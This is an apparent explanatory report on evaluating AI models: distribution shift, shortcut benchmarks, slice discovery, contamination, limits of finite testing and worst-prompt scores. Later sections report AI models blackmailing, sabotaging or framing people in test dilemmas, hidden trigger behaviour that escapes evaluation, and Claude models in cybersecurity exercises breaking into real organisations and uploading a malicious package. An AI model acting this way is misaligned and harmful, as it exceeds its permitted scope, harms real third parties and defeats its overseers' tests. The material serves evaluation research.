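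For ordinary photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had language models suggest descriptions of what set the selected images apart. "Frost" and "motion blur" are plausible for wildlife cameras, but "extreme weather conditions" is odd for sketches, as is "x-ray or radiographic" for a collection of everyday objects. The researchers found these descriptions inconsistent. Picking the images that differ most from the training data, as measured by CLIP, also did not reproduce the reversals, so the failing examples are not simply the ones that look unusual.

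The reversals did not carry over to general-purpose models that combine images and language, which the team tested on the same subsets without training them on the task. These models' accuracies on the ID data and on the selected examples had correlations of 0.62 to 1.00. The team warns against calling the models robust, since both kinds of data may be unfamiliar to them, or both familiar. A subset on which classifiers trained on four X-ray collections fail is therefore a poor ready-made test for a model with different training data. The evaluator would have to repeat the search with models trained like the one under test, and few organisations could train hundreds of large language models to do this.

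### Benchmarks that cannot detect a shortcut

Doctors insert a chest tube to treat a collapsed lung. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical dataset in which many images of collapsed lungs showed the tube, and a model learned to look for it. Such a model would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks cannot reveal this kind of failure. A benchmark is *misspecified* for the purpose if a model that uses every correlation in its training data still does well on the OOD data. For the benchmark to reward a model that ignores the shortcut, it has to satisfy

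$$\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{stable}}) > \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{all}}),$$

where $f_{\text{stable}}$ is the best model that uses only features whose meaning stays the same, and $f_{\text{all}}$ is the best model on the training distribution.

Meeting this condition can take a large shift. Suppose half the patients are sick, and a model takes two numbers as input, one measuring the lung and one measuring how tube-like the image looks. In the training data, both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. The best model adds the two numbers. At a new hospital, the lung measure is unchanged, but the tube measure is centred on t for sick patients and −t for healthy ones.

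| Tube measure at the new hospital | Model that uses both | Model that uses only the lung |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1, as in training | 92% | 84% |
| t = 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| t = 0 | 76% | 84% |
| t = −1 | 50% | 84% |

The model that ignores tubes scores higher only if t is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. So if the tube measure loses half its strength in a benchmark, the model that relies on this spurious correlation still scores higher, even though the correlation has shifted.

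Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that a benchmark meeting their conditions should not have a strong positive correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but most leading benchmarks do. This could be another reason Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz earlier found that no training method for new domains clearly beat ordinary training. If using every correlation raises a model's score on a benchmark, a method that removes some of them is unlikely to beat ordinary training.

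A strong line indicates that a benchmark is unsuitable as a test for shortcuts, but the absence of a line does not make it suitable, because bad labels or a few extreme models can also break the pattern. OODSelect chooses its subsets to have no rising line, so the absence of one is not independent evidence that they test for shortcuts. A misspecified benchmark can still be useful for other purposes. If the next hospital resembles the one in the benchmark, the average is a sound forecast of average accuracy there, and a model that uses tubes may well have higher average accuracy, even though it fails patients without them.

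Stanford HAI reports that the researchers advise prioritizing benchmarks that don't show "accuracy on the line" and warn against averaging results across datasets. The second recommendation is easier to adopt because an evaluator can keep the ordinary benchmarks and report their results separately.

### Noisy training labels and curved relations

Accuracy on the line can also fail because of how developers train their models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on coloured digits until they fitted every training label, including labels the team had deliberately made wrong. Colour predicted the label less reliably in the OOD test than in training. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but were negatively correlated when many were.

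The team then trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a clue to the label, and corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted every noisy label, higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Among models that did not fit every label, the correlation was positive but weaker than with clean labels, so the spurious clue alone was not enough to make it negative.

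To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on *nuisance features*, details that have nothing to do with the task. These do little harm until a shift changes them. For a linear model that uses k nuisance features, Sanyal and colleagues prove that a shift makes a previously correct answer wrong with probability at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

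The nuisance weights have magnitudes between τ and M, γ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against them, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest score the model gives to any input. If τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, the bound is 12% with 25 nuisance features and 99.97% with 100. More training data bring more wrong labels to memorise, and in the team's linear simulations, larger noisy datasets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. The bound assumes that the shift leaves the useful features alone and pushes against the model's weights, so it describes how a failure can happen but doesn't predict how often.

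The relation can also be curved. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets. Typically, a majority group made up 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%, while the out-of-distribution test set contained equal numbers of both. When they plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the models formed a crescent instead of a line. The crescent was more pronounced on datasets with a spurious correlation, and controlled experiments confirmed that strengthening the correlation bends it further. Along part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

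If M and m are a model's accuracies on the majority and the minority, then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 0.5M + 0.5m .$$

Suppose one model scores 90% on the majority and 50% on the minority, and another scores 95% and 46%. ID accuracy rises from 86% to 90.1% and OOD accuracy from 70% to 70.5%, even though accuracy on the minority falls by 4 points. Because the minority makes up half of the OOD test, OOD accuracy falls only when accuracy on the minority drops by more than accuracy on the majority rises. The line can therefore rise while accuracy on the minority steadily declines.

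These exceptions matter for predicting OOD accuracy without labels. One approach estimates it from how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled OOD inputs, but Liang and colleagues found that this systematically overestimates accuracy when there are spurious correlations. *ODP-Bench* (2025) also found that current prediction methods fail on groups defined by a strong spurious correlation. The methods worked much better on groups defined by the object in the picture, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

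A second OOD test may also add less than it seems to. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tunes language models and compares their scores on several OOD test sets after removing the part that ID accuracy explains. If two OOD tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.9 with ID accuracy, the correlation that remains is

$$\frac{0.8-0.9\times0.9}{1-0.9^2} \approx -0.05 .$$

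In that case a model that did unexpectedly well on one test would have no advantage on the other.

### Finding where a single model fails

OODSelect compares many models, but an evaluator often has only one and wants to know where it fails. *Slice discovery* searches that model's test results for a *slice*, a set of similar inputs with a high error rate. Early tools such as Slice Finder and DivExplorer rely on recorded attributes. Newer methods work directly on images or text:

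1. Convert each test input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for inputs with similar content.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters, or search among them for regions with many errors.
3. Describe each failing cluster in words, usually with the help of a language model.
4. Collect new inputs that fit the description and measure the error rate on them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced an influential version, Domino, in 2022. It embeds images and text in the same space, so it can match a cluster of images to a phrase, and it takes the model's errors into account when clustering. In a test with 1,235 known slices, Domino recovered only 36%, though this was more than earlier methods recovered.

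In 2025, Zeng and colleagues introduced EvalTree for language models. It uses a language model to label each benchmark question with the capability it requires, then arranges the questions in a tree, with broad capabilities near the root and narrow ones in the branches. The branches where the tested model scores poorly form its *weakness profile*. On a set of mathematics problems and a collection of real chatbot requests, these profiles were more precise and complete than those from earlier methods. Training data collected for these weaknesses also improved a model more than data chosen in other ways, which suggests that the weaknesses were real.

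EvalTree builds its tree from the questions alone and analyzes the model's errors afterwards. This makes accidental findings less likely, because the errors can't influence how the questions are grouped. A method that uses errors to form the clusters can, in the extreme, put all the mistakes in a cluster of their own and report an error rate of 100%.

Even clusters drawn without the errors need confirmation, because the winner's curse affects the worst cluster just as it affects the worst named group. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) gives a rule for the equivalent problem in the search for trading strategies. If K independent searches have nothing to find, the largest result will be about

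$$\sqrt{2\ln(2K)}$$

standard errors from zero. For 100 searches this gives 3.3 (the exact figure is about 2.7), well above the 1.96 that usually counts as significant, and for a million it gives 5.4. The threshold grows slowly, so an evaluator with a fixed list of clusters can simply demand a stronger result. The rule is no help when a method can redraw the clusters freely, because then nobody can count the independent searches.

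### Confirming a slice on new examples

The best way to confirm a slice is to test it on inputs that weren't used to find it. The evaluator must decide whether each new input belongs to the slice before seeing whether the model gets it right. If the overall error rate is 10%, the evaluator might test 100 new members of the slice and accept the slice if the model makes at least 16 mistakes. A slice whose true error rate is also 10% would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 20% would pass about 87% of the time. An evaluator who tests 100 candidate slices this way should still expect about four to pass even if all of them have a true error rate of 10%.

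OODSelect's final test uses new models on the same examples, so it shows that the reversal holds for those X-rays. It doesn't show whether the next thousand patients will include a similar subset, or how to recognise one. To find out, an evaluator could split the OOD data in half, search one half for a failing subset, train a classifier to recognise the selected examples from the images alone, and apply it to the other half. If the examples it picks there don't show the reversal, the original subset may have consisted of isolated oddities such as wrong labels, or the classifier may have failed to learn what the examples share.

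People can help judge whether a slice is coherent, but they also see patterns in random collections. A useful test is to give reviewers a description of the slice and ask them which new inputs fit it, without telling them which ones the model got wrong. If reviewers agree with one another and the model's error rate is higher on the inputs they select than on the rest, the description identifies a real weakness. Including descriptions of random subsets shows how often a meaningless description would pass the test.

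A slice may be real even if nobody can describe it. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features people have not been able to see. If the reversal or the high error rate also appears on new examples, the evaluator should report the slice even without a description. Developers can then use the classifier that recognises the slice's members to send those cases to a person.

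## What can be claimed when the possible inputs are open-ended

Searching a test set can only find failures on inputs that someone has already collected. General-purpose models will receive many other inputs, which are hard to anticipate because developers rarely disclose all their training data and nobody can list a model's future uses.

### What OOD means for a general-purpose model

To call an input OOD, an evaluator needs a reference distribution, and a modern language model has several. Developers first train the model to predict text from an enormous collection (pre-training). They then train it on example instructions with good answers, and finally adjust it with ratings of its answers or rewards for finished tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore define OOD separately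 for each stage. An input x is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

$$p_k(x) < \tau_k ,$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability of x in the data for stage k and $\tau_k$ is a threshold. It is OOD for the whole model if it is OOD for any stage that matters to the task.

A programming request in an unusual format may resemble plenty of code in the pre-training data but none of the example instructions. A model that fails on such a request probably has the necessary knowledge but hasn't learned to follow that kind of instruction.

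It is hard to set a probability threshold below which text counts as unfamiliar. Almost any prompt of a few hundred words is unique, so the probability of that exact prompt is tiny even if everything in it is familiar. A threshold on raw probability would mostly separate long prompts from short ones. An evaluator therefore needs a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can change which prompts count as new.

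The evaluator also needs the data. Wang and colleagues call a stage's distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset are available, and unobservable if there is no sample. The pre-training data of commercial models usually fall into the last two categories. An evaluator can still make narrower claims, such as that an input differs from a named public collection or concerns an event after the model's training ended.

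An unfamiliar input does not always cause a failure. For example, a model with a search tool can look up yesterday's news. A model may also fail at a familiar kind of task, such as long multiplication without a calculator, even after seeing a great deal of arithmetic in training.

A use is *open-ended*, in the same paper's terms, if nobody can list or bound the possible shifts when the system is designed. No set of shifts fixed at that point can cover them all. This is true almost by definition, but it applies to every worst case in the earlier sections, because each was a supremum over a fixed set. Shifts can also combine, as when a doctor asks about a new drug, for an unusual group of patients, in a format the model has rarely seen. An evaluator can test 20 possible changes separately in 20 tests, but testing every combination would take more than a million.

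### When the test has leaked into the training data

When training data are undisclosed, a question that looks new may also be familiar to the model because of *contamination*, the presence of test material in training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how websites and other datasets quickly copy new benchmarks, making it hard for developers to keep the benchmarks out of later training data.

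*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports an experiment with small language models (34 to 344 million parameters). The researchers put between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test into the training data. Scores on the test rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, so the figure of 100 may not apply to them.

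Finding a test question in a model's training data doesn't show how much that exposure raised the model's score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this effect with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offered four values, only one of which made the program work as required, and nothing in the task revealed which. For each of two models and two kinds of task, Singh trained one copy on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half. Every task therefore had scores from a copy that had seen its answer and a copy that hadn't.

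Model copies that hadn't seen the answer were right about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Copies that had seen it scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher. This gain barely changed when Singh reworded the tasks, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tables or functions in them were restructured. Rewording a leaked question evidently doesn't make it equivalent to an unseen one. The size of the gain depends on choices such as repeating each answer 32 times in training, so subtracting these figures from a commercial model's score wouldn't reliably correct for leaked answers.

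In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's post-training data for items with the same content as a test question but different wording. Standard filters miss these items because they compare strings of text. Further training on such items also raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Holding back part of a benchmark is therefore weak protection, because the score on that part can rise without a matching rise in the broader ability.

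Contamination can also distort comparisons between groups. If the English version of an exam has been online for years and a translation is new, exposure may raise only the English score and exaggerate the gap between languages. Conversely, leaked questions from a small group can hide a real weakness in that group.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a safety test. The test placed Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered this to 15%, and training on examples that also gave ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. Expanding this second set to 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) lowered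 the rate to about 1%.

But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A model trained on only 3 million tokens of different examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice, did as well on the original test and better on an audit. The test scores alone could not have distinguished the two models. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

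One response is to write new questions for every evaluation. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, do this every six months with recent research papers. A program shuffles sentences and asks for the right order, removes sentences and asks what fits the gap, or asks which passage comes next. The team keeps the questions secret until the test, then publishes and retires them. To estimate how far public benchmarks flatter a model, the team compares its public score p with its private score c in the same field. For one pair of tests the measure is

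$$\frac{2(p-c)}{p+c}.$$

Some Qwen and Phi models scored above 1, which for a single pair means the public score is more than three times the private one.

This is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems, because the two tests also differ in difficulty and format. The ordering task has four options, so a model that gets 75% on a public benchmark and guesses on this task would score exactly 1 with no contamination. Several models did far worse than guessing. Qwen3-14B was right about 5% of the time, compared with about 30% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The evaluation cut off answers at 50 tokens and required an exact match, so some models may have failed to give an answer in the expected form. Comparing old and new questions of the same type would better isolate the effect of exposure.

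### Why no finite test covers every input

Even a test made entirely of fresh questions covers only a finite number of inputs. If model f answers all of them correctly, another model g could give the same answers on those inputs and wrong answers on every other input. An evaluator couldn't distinguish f from g using the test results, because they would be identical. Any upper limit on the error over all inputs must therefore be 100% to allow for g.

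The argument also applies to the length of a test. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) uses a program that counts down from a number d and then performs a forbidden action at step 2d + 3. If the evaluator watches for 1,000 steps, a program with d = 500 passes the test and then misbehaves at step 1,003. However long the test is, a program with a large enough d will pass it and misbehave afterward. This matters for AI agents, which may work on one task for many hours.

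Random testing helps only with failures that are common enough in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, compares a safe model with one that is identical except on certain *trigger* inputs. These make up a share ε of test inputs but a share δ of real use, like snow for a car tested mostly in dry weather. If L is the extra loss on trigger inputs, then after m random tests every method of estimating the loss in real use has an expected error of at least

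$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for one of the two models. Suppose triggers are 1 in 10,000 test inputs and half of real use, and the unsafe model always fails on them. After 1,000 tests there is still a 90% chance that no trigger has appeared, and the guaranteed error is 11 percentage points.

Srivastava also considers an evaluator who chooses each query based on earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered at random, no choice of query is better than another. But scattered triggers are on average just as rare in real use as in tests, and in the same example the guaranteed error is only about 0.002 points. Srivastava needs a cryptographic lock, whose key only the deployment environment has, to construct a failure that is rare in tests, universal in use and impossible to find by any practical search. Ordinary failures are probably easier to find because they tend to cluster around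 a topic, language or kind of task.

Real models may not behave like g, but test results alone cannot rule it out, so an evaluator who wants an upper limit must add an assumption. One could assume that similar inputs get similar answers, although small changes of wording sometimes change a language model's answer completely. Another option is to examine the model's internal state. Srivastava analyses a probe that uses this state to detect when a trigger is active, but the method requires samples from real use and known error rates for the probe. The most common assumption is that the tests are a random sample from a stated distribution.

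### What a finite test can establish

An evaluator can always report the worst score over a declared list of groups, languages or conditions. If each entry has enough examples and the evaluator corrects for having selected the worst score, the result is valid for that list, and readers can see what the list omits.

An evaluator can also report the worst failure a search found. One reproducible failure, however unusual the input, gives a lower bound on the worst-case error.

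An upper bound is possible for distributions close to the tested one. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests drawn at random from distribution P. If its true failure rate on P were r, it would pass them all with probability $(1-r)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\% ,$$

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Now let the inputs shift to a distribution Q in which no input is more than 20 times as likely as before, the same kind of limit on the density ratio that defined the worst subpopulation. If r(x) is the chance of failure on input x, then

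$$\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x) \;\le\; 20\sum_x P(x)\,r(x) \;\le\; 20 \times 0.1\% = 2\% .$$

The table gives the bound for other limits on the shift.

| Largest increase in any input's probability | Upper bound after 3,000 passes | Passes needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 20 times | 2% | 60,000 |
| 100 times | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 times | Nearly 100% | 3 million |

The bound is less conservative than it looks. Suppose 1% of a car's test drives take place in snow, and its owner lives where it always snows. Snowy drives are then 100 times as common in use as in testing, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 10%. About 30 of the 3,000 tests were in snow, and those 30 passes alone give an upper bound of 9.5%, which is almost the same. If no test took place in snow, the ratio of snow's frequency in use to its frequency in testing is infinite, and there is no bound.

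The 2% bound would rise to 3.2% if the model failed one of the 3,000 tests, or to 2.5% if instead the grader misses one failure in five at random. Repetition among the tests can raise it much more. If the 3,000 tests are really 300 requests in ten wordings each, and the model always succeeds or fails on all ten wordings of a request, there are only 300 independent tests and the bound is 20%.

### Reliability for particular users or stress tests for everyone

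If a bound holds only near the tested distribution, evaluators can choose that distribution to match a particular group of users. Zhao (2026) argues for this approach in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. Engineers have long used it for conventional software. They describe the expected use with an *operational profile*, which gives the probability of each kind of request and operating condition. Reliability is then the probability that the system works without failure for a stated period or number of tasks under that profile.

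A user's profile, meaning the mix of inputs they give the model, can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model does. Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's work resembled the first test and 10% the second, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the proportions reversed, about 59% would be.

Zhao separates tests meant to find faults from tests meant to decide whether a system is good enough to use. A fault-finding test favours difficult and suspicious cases, so the number of failures it finds is a poor guide to how often users will encounter failures. In a study of nine IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as fixing one fault that causes a failure every five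 years.

A reliability claim has to specify the users, the unit of use, the kind of failure and the version of the system. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a company will accept a customer-service model for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures, such as wrong advice or the disclosure of private data, is below 2.5% per conversation. If the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, the company rejects the model, even though the true rate may well be below 2.5%. A new version of the model or a different mix of customers would require a new assessment.

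Broad stress tests are more useful when nobody knows the profile or when someone is trying to make the system fail. Attackers look for inputs that cause failures, however rare those inputs are in ordinary use. Zhao accepts this and says that security claims need their own adversarial and worst-case tests. Very rare faults also matter more when a system has many users. If a fault makes each copy of a program fail once in 5,000 years, a million copies will fail about 200 times a year.

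A reliability figure is also an average over its profile, so it can hide poor reliability for some group of users. Defining users more narrowly solves this only where there are enough data, and Zhao notes that the evidence may not support a claim for groups with little data. The proposal as a whole is untested, and it doesn't yet extend to agents that act over many steps.

The choice depends mainly on whether the evaluator can describe future use. The company behind the billing service can, because it decides what the service does and can keep records of its conversations, but the developer of the underlying model usually can't. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) divide responsibility for fairness in a similar way in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They want developers to disclose whom they supply and to study how their design choices affect different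 groups, and companies that deploy a model to test it on their own users. One of their examples is speech recognition, which makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses it for transcripts, those errors can become part of the official record, a harm that a general accuracy test wouldn't measure.

The two kinds of testing can share data if the evaluator knows how often each kind of case was sampled. Suppose a difficult type of request makes up 1% of real use, and an evaluator devotes 1,000 of 2,000 tests to it. The model fails 100 of those and 5 of the other 1,000. The raw failure rate is 5.25%, but weighting each type by its share of real use gives

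$$0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 0.5\% \approx 0.6\% .$$

This correction isn't available for an open-ended search, where nobody knows how likely the search was to reach each case.

### A condition that nobody had tested

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model tries to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations, and Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built the exercises knew.

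Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational mistake than to a failure of the models' alignment. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Its pre-release tests had not revealed this, and they had never included an exercise with both mixed signals about whether the setting was real and no solution within the permitted scope.

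Anthropic then built a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In the original review, Anthropic had found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two results involve different mixtures of models and different definitions of harm, but they suggest that the behaviour was rare largely because the conditions for it were rare. A low failure rate across all the earlier exercises would have given no useful upper bound on the failure rate under these conditions.

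In every simulated run with severe harm, Mythos 5 had reasoned, this time correctly, that the systems, or at least the people and organisations it met, were not real. Evaluators can't safely include real victims in a test, so they have to infer how a model would act towards them, which is the behaviour that matters most. As a partial substitute, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original incident and strengthened the evidence that the setting was real. The model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

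### What an unsuccessful search proves

Anthropic used an automated auditor for the simulated exercise. In most such tools, an evaluator describes a behaviour of concern, and a language model invents situations in which it might occur. The same model plays the people and computer systems in each situation, adapting to what the tested model does, and another model grades the transcript. The auditor can then vary the most promising situations and try again, which tests a far wider range of situations than a fixed list of questions.

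The resulting failure rates depend on the auditor as well as the tested model. Anthropic expects its rates to be higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because the auditor tries to provoke harmful behaviour. It also doesn't know how often the conditions for these failures occur in real use, and it is cautious about using the results to rank models precisely.

When a search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain weakness. If the search would detect the weakness 30% of the time when it is present, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 41%. If the search would detect it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%.

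Evaluators can estimate this detection rate by running the search on a model known to have the weakness. In another simulation, the auditor gave models an opportunity to attack a copy of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight released or production models tested attacked it. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs, with an interval from 26% to 52%. This shows that the simulation can detect the behaviour, so the lack of attacks by the other eight models is more informative. The simulation may still miss a model that misbehaves less readily or recognises that it is in a simulation.

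The search for past incidents had the same problem. Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and it missed a set in which models had also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set. For a second review, an initial scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then examined. This review found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. It is much stronger evidence than the first because it covered more records and recovered every known case. However, those four cases may have been easier to recognise than one that nobody has found, so finding all of them could overstate how reliably the review detects unknown incidents.

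## The worst score across rephrasings and repeated answers

Even if an evaluator knows which requests a model will receive, the score on each one can vary. One user asks for a blog post of at least 400 words, another asks for the same thing in different words, and the model may satisfy only one of them. It may also answer the same prompt correctly one time and wrongly the next, because language models normally choose each word partly at random.

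### Variation from wording and from sampling

Suppose an evaluator writes five wordings of one request. Model X has an 80% chance of success on each wording. Model Y always succeeds on four of them and always fails on the fifth.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Five answers to one wording all right, averaged over wordings | 33% | 80% |
| One answer to each of the five wordings, all right | 33% | 0% |
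| Success rate on the worst wording | 80% | 0% |

A user of model X who gets a wrong answer can ask again, but a user of model Y who uses the fifth wording will get a wrong answer every time. A test with one answer per wording can't identify the cause of a failure. Model X scores only 33% on such a test, even though it does equally well on every wording.

To measure the effect of wording alone, the evaluator has to sample several answers to each wording and average their scores before looking for the lowest average. That lowest average is still somewhat too low because the averages are noisy, just as the highest observed error among many groups is too high. Setting the model's *temperature* to zero, so that it always picks the likeliest next word, removes most of the randomness. But if a product uses a higher temperature, its users will see more variation than the evaluator measured.

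### Four measures

Researchers use four main scores of this kind:

| Measure | What changes between attempts | Score for one request | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt score | The wording | Lowest score on a fixed list of wordings | Requests |
| Worst-at-k | The sampled answer | Expected lowest score among k answers | Draws of k answers, then questions |
| All-k success, often written pass^k | The sampled answer | Probability that k answers all succeed | Draws of k answers, then tasks |
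| reliable@k | The prompt, with one answer to each | 1 if all k answers pass, otherwise 0 | Requests |

If every answer is scored as either right or wrong, worst-at-k equals all-k success. Reliable@k is then a worst-prompt score with one answer per prompt, except that reliable@k's prompts may ask for slightly different things.

Averaging success rates across tasks and then raising the average to the fifth power underestimates all-5 success when the rates differ. If a model always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on another, its all-5 success rates are 100% and 3%, which average to about 52%. Averaging first gives 75%, and raising that to the fifth power gives only 24%.

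### Estimates from a limited number of answers

Suppose an evaluator samples n answers to a question and c of them are right. The unbiased estimate of the probability that k answers would all be right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no wrong one. With 9 right answers out of 10 and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets and 126 of them leave out the wrong answer, so the estimate is 0.50.

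Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 0.59 instead. That would be correct if the model's true success rate were exactly 0.9, but the evaluator only has an estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut is too high on average, because lucky samples raise the result by more than unlucky samples lower it. If a model with a true success rate of 0.9 took this ten-answer test many times, the shortcut would average 0.65, while the unbiased estimate would average the true value, 0.59.

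An unbiased estimate of the probability that all k answers are right needs at least k answers per question. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this requirement for the probability that at least one of k answers is right, and the same argument applies when all k must be right. With n answers marked right or wrong, an unbiased estimate exists only for polynomials in the success rate p of degree n or less, and $p^k$ has degree k. Ten answers per question therefore can't give an unbiased estimate for k = 20, and any figure reported for k = 20 from those answers is an extrapolation.

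For graded answers, the evaluator sorts the n scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and computes

$$\widehat{\text{worst-at-}k} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\; s_{(i)} .$$

The fraction is the probability that the i-th lowest score is the minimum among k randomly chosen answers, which happens when the other k − 1 answers all come from the n − i answers ranked above it. For example, if five answers score 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their mean is 0.64. For k = 2, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so worst-at-2 is 0.48. Worst-at-5 is the lowest score, 0.2. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the one for all-k success.

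These estimates are noisy for a single question. With ten answers and a true success rate of 0.9, the standard error of the all-5 estimate is 33 percentage points. Averaged over 500 similar questions, it falls to about 1.5 points.

More answers per question can't replace more questions. With M tasks and n answers to each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}\right),$$

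where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. Extra answers shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which would make many chance differences between models look real.

### The worst of eleven wordings

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), an early study of wording, shows how much the number of attempts matters. GPT-4 wrote ten rephrasings of each request in a small set of everyday tasks, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. An automatic judge then estimated the probability that each model's answer was better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. The seven models tested are now long out of date.

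The team calculated the average lowest and highest scores for every possible subset of the eleven wordings. For Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, the results were:

| Wordings in the subset | Average lowest score | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 41.97 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 52.18 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 |

The 29.18 is an average over all eleven wordings, and the original wording alone scored 32.23. Every row uses the same model and the same answers, but the worst-prompt score falls from 29.18 to 9.38 as more wordings are included. Stopping at five wordings would have given a score 50% higher than the final one. Cao and colleagues considered ten rephrasings enough, but the score was still falling by about half a point with each extra wording.

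A worst-prompt score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many wordings were tested and who or what wrote them. Fluent rephrasings by GPT-4 cover a different range from the messages of hurried users or people writing in a second language, and an attacker who searches for a failure will produce lower scores than either. The list of wordings is the shift set defined earlier. Even if wording made no difference, variation in the sampled answers or the judge's verdicts would put the lowest of eleven scores well below the average.

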